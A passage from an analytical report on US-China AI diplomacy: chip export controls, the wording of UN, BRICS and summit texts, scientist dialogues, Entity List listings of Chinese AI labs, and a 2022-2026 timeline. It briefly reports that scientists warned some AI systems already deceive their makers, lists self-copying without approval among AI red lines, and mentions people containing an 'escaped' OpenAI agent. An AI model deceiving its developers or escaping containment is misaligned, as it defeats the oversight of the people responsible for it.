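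The most likely explanation is that the other members do not share China's grievance to the same degree. The United Arab Emirates had agreed with Trump two months earlier on a huge data centre complex that would run on American chips. India also wants American chips and generally avoids anti-Western language. The members could agree to condemn sanctions in general, as the group has done for years, but accusing the United States of sabotaging other countries' AI might have harmed some members' interests.

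The AI statement also links safety and access more closely than any of the other texts. The leaders wrote that countries "must collectively promote innovation in and access to AI technologies" while addressing immediate and long-term risks. A Chinese negotiator could cite this to argue that safety and access belong in the same talks. But the sentence does not make either conditional on the other, and it lets each country act according to its own policies and "security considerations", the same reason Washington gives for the chip controls.

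### What China asked for at the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted the capacity-building resolution, 78/311, without a vote on 1 July 2024, according to its own record. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes more than 140 countries as "saying yes", but that is the number of co-sponsors.

Chinese diplomats held four rounds of consultations with other governments before submitting the draft, A/78/L.86, according to Xinhua. The hard bargaining was over by the time it was submitted, and the UN does not publish the versions that circulate earlier. It is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, that China first asked for a line against coercive measures and settled for something weaker.

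The best evidence is in the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), where the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and cooperation. The sentence is out of place among paragraphs on skills, finance and internet connections, and it does not specify any actions.

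The sentence resembles an older compromise. In the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which every UN member state accepted in 2015, governments strongly urged each other to refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures "not in accordance with international law". The United States could accept that wording because it considers its own sanctions lawful. The 2024 sentence may have begun as a sanctions clause, but it is even weaker. It does not mention unilateral measures, economics or trade, or ask governments to refrain from anything.

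The Assembly also softened the claim to access. In the 2023 Initiative, China asserted "equal rights to develop and use AI". Under the resolution, member states should enjoy "equal opportunities", and only "while respecting intellectual property rights". The Assembly encourages rich countries to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that leaves the seller free to refuse.

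### "Non-discriminatory business environment"

Beijing's favorite part of the resolution is paragraph 6, in which the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) included this phrase in its opening sentence, before it mentioned training or infrastructure. After the adoption, reporters asked Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, about American restrictions. He said that China firmly opposed them and that they would divide the world's AI standards. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had published draft limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

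A Chinese lawyer can make a decent case that the paragraph covers chip controls. The Assembly wants non-discrimination "across the life cycle" of AI systems, and the stages listed in the preamble include development, sale and procurement. A rule that lets a French hospital buy the processors it needs but stops a Chinese one looks like discrimination.

An American lawyer could argue that the paragraph covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and that a chip is not an AI system. The lawyer could also point out that the Assembly limits the whole resolution to "the non-military domain", while Washington defends the controls as a way to keep advanced AI from China's army. But the controls also apply to civilian buyers throughout China, which weakens the second argument.

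Non-discrimination is also a principle of trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to treat one member's trade worse than another's, except to protect essential security interests. China filed a complaint there against the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation could not judge matters of national security. The American negotiators at the UN were therefore accepting a term that their government had already accepted in a binding treaty, and that treaty had not stopped the controls.

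The resolution's paragraph on barriers covers those faced by people such as women and girls, people with disabilities and those living in rural areas, and does not mention export licences. Readers can easily take the resolution for something stronger. For example, a note by the American Society of International Law summarises it as encouraging stakeholders to "reduce technology barriers".

### Why Washington could join, and what it had asked for itself

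The Chinese resolution borrowed heavily from the American-led resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, which it reaffirms in its opening lines. It took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from that resolution's title, along with its list of life-cycle stages and its exclusion of military AI. The Chinese resolution also refers to human rights throughout, which is not typical of Beijing's own AI documents. A spokesman for the American mission to the UN said afterwards that the negotiated text furthered the approach Washington had set out in March.

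Refusing would also have hurt the US diplomatically. Most of the co-sponsors were developing countries asking for training, money and infrastructure, and the United States would have been voting against those things over one vague paragraph on business.

The American resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. According to *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49*, a summary in AGORA, an American database of AI laws, the Assembly also resolves in it to bridge digital divides and encourages capacity-building, alongside regulation, human rights and data governance. The two texts differ mainly in emphasis. The Chinese-led one has more on finance, laboratories and cooperation among developing countries, and its preamble includes the sentence about unlawful actions.

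China co-sponsored the American text although it contained no complaint about sanctions and the United States had tightened its chip rules only five months earlier. A little over three months later, the United States supported China's text. Such mutual backing is common at the UN, but this was also the clearest case of the two governments keeping AI texts separate from the chip dispute.

### Bletchley and Shanghai

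The same thing had happened at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. The declaration his government accepted warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. It does not include that right, but it welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity.

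China had much more control over the wording at Shanghai than it does at the UN. Its Foreign Ministry published the declaration in the name of the conference, and governments did not have to negotiate each line, as they do at the UN. Yet the declaration does not mention monopolies, exclusive groups or coercive measures. Its commitments include avoiding technical barriers, spreading AI infrastructure fairly and giving the UN the leading role. The Chinese organisers evidently wanted a mild text, as they did again for the conference's 2025 action plan.

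### The two lists of September 2026

Xi and Trump did not sign a joint statement. Each government published its own list, and the two are almost identical on AI. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House used the same words but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The match suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording together.

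Xinhua's list does not mention chips or sanctions, but its fifth item covers export controls indirectly. In it, the leaders endorse an extension of what their trade teams agreed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. As part of that deal, the United States promised to suspend for a year a rule applying the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it, and China promised to suspend new controls on rare earths. The two governments therefore addressed trade blacklists in September, but as a trade matter and without any of the stock phrases.

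The White House statement refers to American concerns about supplies of rare earths, whose export China had restricted in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also welcomes new Chinese export controls on two chemicals that criminals use to make fentanyl.

Xi came closest to a protest in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), where he says that the right thing for the two countries in AI is "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". "Guard against" would cover chip controls, but also much else. The ministry presents the remark as Xi's view and does not list it among the agreed points. Wang Yi summarized the AI agreement by saying that the leaders would use the dialogue well and jointly prevent misuse,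 according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

China may have gained the word "respect" between May and September. Liu points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that after the May summit, the White House described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's September list has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats often use "respect" in arguments about sanctions, though a reader in Washington would hardly notice it. Liu calls the May result a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. That description also fits September.

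### How well the pattern holds

One would expect the anti-sanction wording to survive among partners who share the grievance, soften at the UN and vanish where Washington has to agree. The texts broadly fit, but there are several exceptions:

- The wording on AI weakened even with Russia, which shares the grievance more than anyone.
- BRICS left the phrase out of its AI statement while keeping it in its general declaration.
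- The Shanghai Declaration is mild although Washington had no say in it. So is the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which China signed and the United States refused to. Paris had European signatories, many of whom have chip or sanctions policies of their own.
- The UN does not always soften. China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses of technology kept its complaint about export restrictions and passed over Western opposition.

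China could probably have won a UN vote in 2024 on an AI resolution with harsher wording against sanctions, but only with the support of perhaps half the members and over the open opposition of the West. It chose consensus, so it had to use wording that its most reluctant partner would accept. The wording of such texts depends less on the forum than on whether China needs everyone's agreement and how strongly the participant least aggrieved by sanctions objects. Beijing weighs the value of broad agreement each time, and on AI it has mostly chosen agreement over criticizing sanctions.

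Alternatively, Chinese diplomats may not have tried very hard to include wording against sanctions. No public evidence shows that they proposed any for Bletchley or the September lists, so it may be absent because they thought it out of place in a safety text, not because Washington struck it out.

### What a signature commits a government to

General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, and the other texts are political declarations rather than treaties. A company cannot challenge a refused chip licence in court by citing paragraph 6, and joining the consensus did not require the US Commerce Department to change its rules.

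Agreeing to a text gives other governments something to quote. When American diplomats defend the chip controls at the UN, their Chinese counterparts can remind them that they accepted the wording in paragraph 6 on a non-discriminatory business environment. The Americans can use the same wording against China. China's internet regulator has to clear generative AI services before companies offer them to the public, and the main American chatbots are not available there. Beijing would call this ordinary regulation, but anyone who takes paragraph 6 seriously has to ask why it would let China keep out American AI but not let the US hold back chips.

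Softer wording is less useful to either side. "Mutually agreed terms" lets the seller decide on every sale, and a concern about unlawful "actions" binds only a government that accepts that its own actions are unlawful. China signed a stronger sentence with Russia, but it commits only those two countries and concerns what others should stop doing.

No signatory promises, or reserves the right, to hold back on safety until barriers come down. The most specific promises between China and the United States are the November meeting and the incident channel, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kinds of incident would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments can argue about those details without mentioning chips, but the wording of the agreed item would not stop a Chinese official from bringing chips up.

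## Unofficial dialogues and the blacklisting of Chinese AI institutes

American and Chinese diplomats keep the chip dispute out of AI texts that both governments have to accept. Participants in unofficial dialogues sign only for themselves, so they could raise it more freely, but whether they do seems to depend on who attends. Computer scientists have issued five joint statements on AI safety since 2023 with almost nothing about chips. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy, including some from the Chinese chip industry, recommended changes to both the chip controls and the blacklists.

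### What the scientists signed

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (Berkeley), and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (both professors at Tsinghua) convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has met near Oxford (2023), in Beijing and Venice (2024), in Shanghai (2025) and in London (2026), according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

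The group published its first statement on 31 October 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened the chip controls. In the text, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the scientists call capacity-building one of the keys to managing AI's risks and sharing its benefits, which is similar to the language Chinese diplomats use. They also asked governments to "rein in reckless competition" but did not mention export controls.

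At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted "broad access to the benefits of AI technologies", but IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would give a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met common safety standards. This is close to the old arms control bargain of restraint in return for access, which China's official AI documents lack. The signatories did not specify whether "markets" included the market for chips. If it did, a country that passed the audit would have a much better argument for buying American processors than China has now.

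An American official could also cite the same paragraph in support of export controls, because the scientists wanted to "prevent the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies". Fu Ying and the heads of several Chinese laboratories still signed the document.

In Venice that September, the scientists asked states to "carve out AI safety" as an area of cooperation, separate from competition over AI capabilities. This compartmentalisation is the opposite of making safety cooperation conditional on chips. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mentions chips once, as a tool for checking that countries keep their promises, because designers could build monitoring features into the hardware. After the 2025 dispute over suspected backdoors in Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials would probably be wary of any monitoring feature in an American chip.

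The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was the first after Washington blacklisted two institutions whose leaders had taken part in earlier rounds. The scientists warned that some AI systems already deceive their makers, and they called for safety testing, verifiable red lines and research into systems that are safe by design. *Special Edition* (2025), by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, mentions nothing in it about chips or blacklists. But it also reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, voiced a related grievance within days, telling a ministerial meeting in Shanghai that technological monopolies were among the major challenges in AI.

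The London statement of April 2026 is the best evidence that the Chinese scientists did not make their cooperation conditional on access to chips. The signatories wanted governments and developers to delay the release of models with dangerous cyber abilities, and considered this "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". Such delays would affect Chinese companies most, because they mostly publish their models' weights. Yao and Zhang signed the statement, and the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains no request about export controls in return. However, professors cannot make commitments on behalf of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

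### Why the statements are silent

At least some of the Chinese participants object to the controls. Fu signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Between the Venice and Shanghai statements, she complained in her own name about American efforts to hold back China's technology, in her article after the Paris summit. She evidently regards a joint statement as the wrong place for the complaint, or knows that her co-signatories would not accept it.

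A sentence against US chip controls would surely have lost the group signatures, as would one in favour. Samuel Bowman, who signed the group's statements in Venice and Shanghai, works for Anthropic, which has publicly argued for stricter controls. The scientists also chose to address extreme risks from advanced AI, a subject on which they agree more than their governments do.

The organisers do not publish what people say in the sessions. Their account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the scientists met senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Organisers have good reason to report enthusiasm and leave out an argument over chips, so outsiders would not know if a Chinese participant had complained informally about the controls.

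The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua began in 2019, three years before the first controls on AI chips, and focused on military uses of AI. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, described it in a joint article in 2020. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never strike and how to keep humans in control of such weapons. These topics did not require them to discuss chips, though the Chinese side may well have raised the subject.

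### A dialogue with the chip industry in the room

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. It met for the eighth time in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, an executive from a silicon company and the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits.

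The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is one of the few published accounts of what Chinese experts say in private about US chip controls, which the participants discussed at length. The Chinese participants described Beijing's restrictions on rare earths as a reciprocal response to American limits on chips and chipmaking tools. Both sides agreed that the chip limits had at first hindered Chinese AI, that leading Chinese companies had responded by innovating faster and using more domestic chips, and that Washington would probably keep most of the limits.

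They recommended that the governments sort goods into civilian and military ones to avoid "over-securitization", which Chinese officials also complain about. They also said that a joint technical group should clarify the criteria for export licences and set up a process for taking companies off control lists, and that the United States should make it easier for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors to get visas for conferences.

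The American participants accepted all this, but the consensus text does not tie any of it to safety. The chip proposals are in the section on semiconductors. In the AI section, the participants proposed talks on compatible methods for testing models, and a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts about losing control of AI. They wanted this dialogue to be "not subject to bilateral pressures", which would include the chip dispute.

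The participants make a general form of the obstacle claim in their conclusion, where they call rebuilding trust the "primary prerequisite" for cooperation across the digital economy. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian attributes a similar view to Chinese diplomats. The participants also recommend that the governments start safety talks first, but they don't explain how the governments could do so.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

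The US government added two participants in the scientists' dialogues to the Entity List within ten weeks of each other in 2025, one under Joe Biden and the other under Donald Trump.

Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and now uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes some of China's best-known language models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement. In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below an acceptable level.

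The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It said they furthered China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that the city government helped to set up in 2018. It had co-hosted the scientists' Beijing meeting, and its founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, signed the first three statements. The US Commerce Department blacklisted it on 25 March 2025, along with many other Chinese organisations, on the grounds that it was developing AI and advanced computing for military purposes. BAAI said it was shocked that Washington would list a private non-profit research institution, said the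 decision had no basis in fact and asked for it to be withdrawn. The listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks, according to The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025).

Outsiders can't check who is right about the military work, because the US government publishes only a sentence or two of reasons for a listing and no evidence. A committee of officials from several American departments decides on listings, and it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens US security or foreign policy. An institute could do research that the Chinese army finds useful and also care about red lines. The published reasons did not mention either institution's safety work, so there is no sign that the committee weighed it.

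Zhipu's reply counts against the claim that the listing is an obstacle. If the listing barely affected the company's business, it presumably did not leave its safety researchers short of equipment either. But Zhipu depended on investors, so it had reason to play down the damage, and a listing can discourage people from working with a company without reducing its sales.

### What a listing forbids

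The Entity List is narrower than many people assume. An American who wants to send something to a listed organisation has to work through three steps:

1. Do the export rules cover the item? They cover goods, software and technical information that are American in origin or located in the United States, and some foreign products made with American technology.
2. Is the listed organisation a party to the transaction, as buyer, middleman, recipient or user?
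3. If the answer to both is yes, the sender needs a licence, even for an ordinary laptop that other buyers in China could receive without one. For most listed organisations the Bureau of Industry and Security starts from refusal.

Emailing a file or explaining a technique over the phone counts as an export. Wilful violations can bring up to twenty years in prison.

The rules do not cover published information, including material in libraries, on open websites or in talks at conferences that anyone may attend. They also exempt the results of scientific research that the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. An American may therefore read and cite BAAI's papers, attend its annual conference, argue with its director about red lines and sign a joint statement with him. None of the scientists' five statements would have needed a licence.

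The list also restricts what Americans send to an organisation but not what they receive from it. For example, the people who contained the escaped OpenAI agent at Hugging Face were using one of Zhipu's open models.

Much of the confusion comes from a different list, the US Treasury's register of people and organisations whose assets it freezes and with whom Americans may do almost no business. Commentators call both lists blacklists, and cautious university lawyers may treat the milder one as if it were the harsher one.

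### Sharing a safety test with a listed laboratory

Suppose a researcher at a university in California has built a test of whether an AI model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The test has a paper that explains the method, code that runs it, and 300 questions with expert answers, which she keeps private. A blacklisted Chinese laboratory wants to use the test on its next model.

| What she does | Does she need a licence? | Why |
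|---|---|---|
| Sends the paper, which is already on her website | No | She has published it |
| Points the laboratory to her code in a public repository | No | She has published it |
| Emails the private questions and answers | Almost certainly | Unpublished technical information would go to a listed organisation |
| Coaches the laboratory's engineers on a video call, using unpublished know-how | Probably | Explaining technology aloud can be an export |
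| Ships a computer set up to run the test | Yes | Even ordinary goods need a licence |
| Downloads the laboratory's open model, tests it herself and publishes the results | No | She sends the laboratory nothing that is not public |

In most fields, a researcher could avoid the Entity List's restrictions by publishing everything. Publishing a safety test would ruin it, because developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The answers might also help a novice cause harm. Because good tests often have to stay secret, the Entity List hinders safety testing more than it hinders most academic work.

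The United States also controls technology for working with dangerous pathogens, so she might need a licence to send some of the questions to any recipient in China, even if the laboratory were removed from the Entity List.

She should also think about who her contact works for. Tang Jie is both a professor at Tsinghua and Zhipu's chief scientist, so sending the questions to his university address would not help her if she knew that Zhipu was going to use them.

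The last option in the table is the most promising, and it does not need the laboratory's permission. But it works only after the model is released, and the point was to test before then. The laboratory would learn that its model helps people grow viruses only after anyone could download it.

### Caution beyond the law

Scientific organisations have sometimes gone further than the law required. In May 2019, days after Washington blacklisted Huawei, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese academics protested, and some resigned from IEEE posts. The Commerce Department then clarified the rules, and IEEE lifted the ban within about a week.

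The Bureau of Industry and Security came to accept that the Entity List was discouraging useful meetings. Some American engineers had grown unsure what they could say in technical standards bodies where Huawei was present, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards. In 2020 the Bureau allowed them to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for writing standards, and in 2022 it extended this exception to other listed organisations. A body that wrote standards for AI safety tests could benefit from the same exception.

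This caution is understandable, since researchers who get the law wrong risk prosecution and can avoid that risk by declining invitations from Beijing. Universities add their own checks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how academics must check their partners against sanctions lists, look into possible military links and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. A suspended US rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones would, if reinstated, require them to check ownership too.

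The scientists' dialogues offer a little evidence on whether listings drive people away. Leaders of BAAI or Zhipu signed each of the first three statements, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists no Shanghai signatories from either institution. Lawyers may have advised against inviting the two institutions' leaders, or the leaders may have stayed away in protest. The change may also reflect the fact that Shanghai institutions hosted that meeting and brought their own people. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice but not in Shanghai, and no listing explains his absence. The organisers have not given a reason for any of these changes.

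There is also evidence that researchers from blacklisted Chinese organisations can still take part in international AI safety work. In May 2026 Singapore held an international meeting to set priorities for AI safety research. The contributors named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include a researcher from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, and one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Singapore's neutrality and the organisers' plan to publish the result probably helped.

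Figures on joint papers are not yet enough to measure the effect. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and has stayed ahead since. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before either listing and includes only a few months under the chip controls. A fall in joint papers after 2025 would also be hard to attribute to the listings, because visa refusals and Chinese limits on travel could also cause it.

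### Which safety topics rivals can share

The legal question is what a researcher may send. Governments also worry about what she ought to send, and Bucknall and colleagues offer the most careful answer so far. They consider four dangers of joint safety research with a rival:

- The work could push forward dangerous AI abilities everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made them much more useful.
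- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets in other fields. Two countries that study how AI might attack power grids would have to describe their power grids.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then assess four kinds of work against these dangers and judge two of them easier for rivals to do together. One is writing protocols, or agreed procedures and best practices. Experts who write down what both sides already know reveal very little. The other is research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Researchers can confirm only what a country has already declared, so they need not discover anything new about its models. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder, although Bucknall and colleagues do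 not advise governments to avoid them.

Dong also favours verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks could happen "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Such checks are one answer to the argument that cooperation needs trust first, because each side would rely on them instead of the other's goodwill.

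Verification is also difficult, especially for chips. Designing monitoring features for AI chips could require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which American controls try to keep from China. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its security. A rival that helped to build the checking system could hide a way to cheat it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. Open development would also help legally, since Americans may share published code with a blacklisted laboratory.

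Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on reasoned judgement and did not measure the risks or compare them with the benefits. Several of them also have a stake in the result. Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues, and Bengio co-founded the series. A sceptic in Washington might rate all four kinds of work as riskier than they do.

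Their ranking still raises a difficulty for the proposals from Chinese scholars and the digital economy dialogue. Almost all of these put model testing near the top, yet evaluation is one of the harder areas to share. The proposals look safer if the two countries share only the outline of a test, such as which abilities to look for and how to score the answers, and each writes its own secret questions, because an outline is closer to a protocol. An American could also avoid the licensing problem by publishing the outline.

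Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident would be easier still. Bucknall and colleagues include a shared definition among the protocols that rivals could write together, as a basis for each country's own reporting system. Beijing and Washington need one for the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Experts from both countries, including those at listed laboratories, could draft it in public without an export licence.

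## Whether talks stopped when controls tightened, 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and November 2026, AI safety talks mostly did not stop when Washington tightened the chip controls or resume when it eased them. One would expect them to do both if Beijing had made the talks conditional on the controls. The claim that the controls are an obstacle to the talks is harder to check against dates, because if it is true, the talks could continue but would achieve less.

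| Date | Change in the controls | What happened to AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter: first China-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | There was no official channel. China endorsed an international text on military AI four months later |
| October 2023 | Tighter: the rules now covered the A800 and H800 | China attended Bletchley two weeks later and agreed to official talks within a month. Geneva and the nuclear statement followed in 2024 |
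| December 2024 to January 2025 | Tighter: high-bandwidth memory, about 140 new Entity List names, Zhipu, and a planned worldwide cap | No second round took place before Biden left office |
| April 2025 | Tighter: Nvidia's H20 needed a licence | There was no channel |
| July 2025 | Looser: Washington agreed to license the H20 | No official AI talks for another 14 months |
| September to November 2025 | Tighter, then suspended: the Entity List rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones | Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but no talks followed |
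| January 2026 | Looser: case-by-case review for the H200 | The leaders agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue |
| May 2026 | Tighter: the Bureau of Industry and Security restated that Chinese companies' overseas units need licences | The first session took place in September |
| November 2026 | Tighter: limits on renting chips abroad | Xi and Trump met three days later. There was no public sign of the session due that month |

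Only four tightenings of US chip controls came when talks existed or Beijing had just agreed to hold them, so only these can show whether it would break talks off. They came in October 2023, December 2024, May 2026 and November 2026. The talks went ahead after the October 2023 and May 2026 tightenings. The December 2024 case is hard to interpret because the American president changed, and the November 2026 case is unresolved.

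### From the first controls to Biden's departure

The October 2022 rules are a weak test because there were no AI talks to cancel. But China still endorsed a call for the responsible use of AI in the military alongside the United States when relations were very bad. This was at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon and the Secretary of State postponed a visit to Beijing.

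The events of October and November 2023 are the best evidence against the claim that China made AI safety talks conditional on chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its second round of chip rules on 17 October. China had two weeks to withdraw from the Bletchley summit, where its presence was already controversial in Britain, but its vice-minister attended. On 15 November, at Woodside, Xi told Biden that suppressing China's technology was an attempt to contain the country and deprive its people of their right to development. He agreed to government talks on AI at the same meeting, which suggests that his complaint was a protest rather than a condition.

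Those talks produced a single meeting, in Geneva. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul, but did not publicly blame chip controls. The blueprint said much the same thing about nuclear weapons as the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that November, which was that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. Beijing may have preferred to make that commitment directly to Washington, where it could get some credit for it.

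Sixteen days after the nuclear statement, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Beijing retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, but it did not withdraw the nuclear statement. A Chinese official could still have concluded that agreeing with Washington about AI safety did not soften the chip controls.

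### The H20 and a year without talks

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which effectively stopped sales. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

No AI talks followed this easing. After the dispute over suspected backdoors in the H20, the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. Neither government seems to have pressed for a safety dialogue. Sullivan's account, that the new administration had little interest in the dialogue it inherited, would explain the lack of talks without reference to chips.

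That autumn Beijing found a much more effective way to fight the controls. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced a broad licensing system for rare earths, the metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and wind turbines, and for related technology. By early November both governments had suspended their measures for a year. When Xi and Trump sealed the truce in Busan, Xi listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, according to the Chinese readout, but he had won relief on the Entity List by threatening to withhold magnets.

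### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, four months after the rule that opened the way for H200 sales. *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (MLex, 2026) describes chip controls as "notably absent" from the summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about having them eased as it pushed for technological self-sufficiency. Greer had said that the controls were not a major topic. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports a stronger version of his remark, that they were not discussed at all.

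Rare earths were also missing from the public part of the summit. Heidi Crebo-Rediker said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* that the question of whether China would extend the truce did not "make a public showing" but loomed over the meetings. Each side's strongest economic leverage over the other therefore stayed in the background, which probably suited both leaders.

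Five days after the main talks, the Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This is the best case for the view that easing the controls helps dialogue. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says that in the preceding six months the United States had eased controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips and equipment, while China had suspended its controls on rare earths. But the whole relationship was improving in those months and both presidents wanted a successful summit, so they might have agreed to the AI dialogue even if the H200 had stayed under a presumption of denial.

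The summer gives a cleaner comparison, because Washington tightened the controls after the leaders had agreed to talk. At the end of May the Bureau restated its licensing requirement for the overseas units of Chinese companies. In a July video call with Bessent, He Lifeng raised concerns about recent trade curbs, according to Global Times. Preparations for the talks continued. According to a Reuters report of 4 September relayed by Chinese Press (2026), a Chinese-language outlet in Canada, the two countries were planning AI safety talks for the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the American side. Reuters said this would be the first formal bilateral meeting on AI of Trump's second term. Asked to confirm the plan, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

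### The September agreement

The session took place on 20 September, during the trade consultations in New York. Nobody has published the length or agenda of the AI discussion, so it could have been a full exchange between specialists or a brief item at the end of the day's talks.

Xi then travelled to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology article dated 25 September, reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published their lists of agreed points that day and the next. The presidents had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel but had not signed anything.

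CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of a later speech by Bessent. So Trump's own reluctance limited how much the dialogue could do.

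The two governments gave different timing for the next exchange. The White House said it would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the first session of the new dialogue would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department responsible, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

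### The November rule

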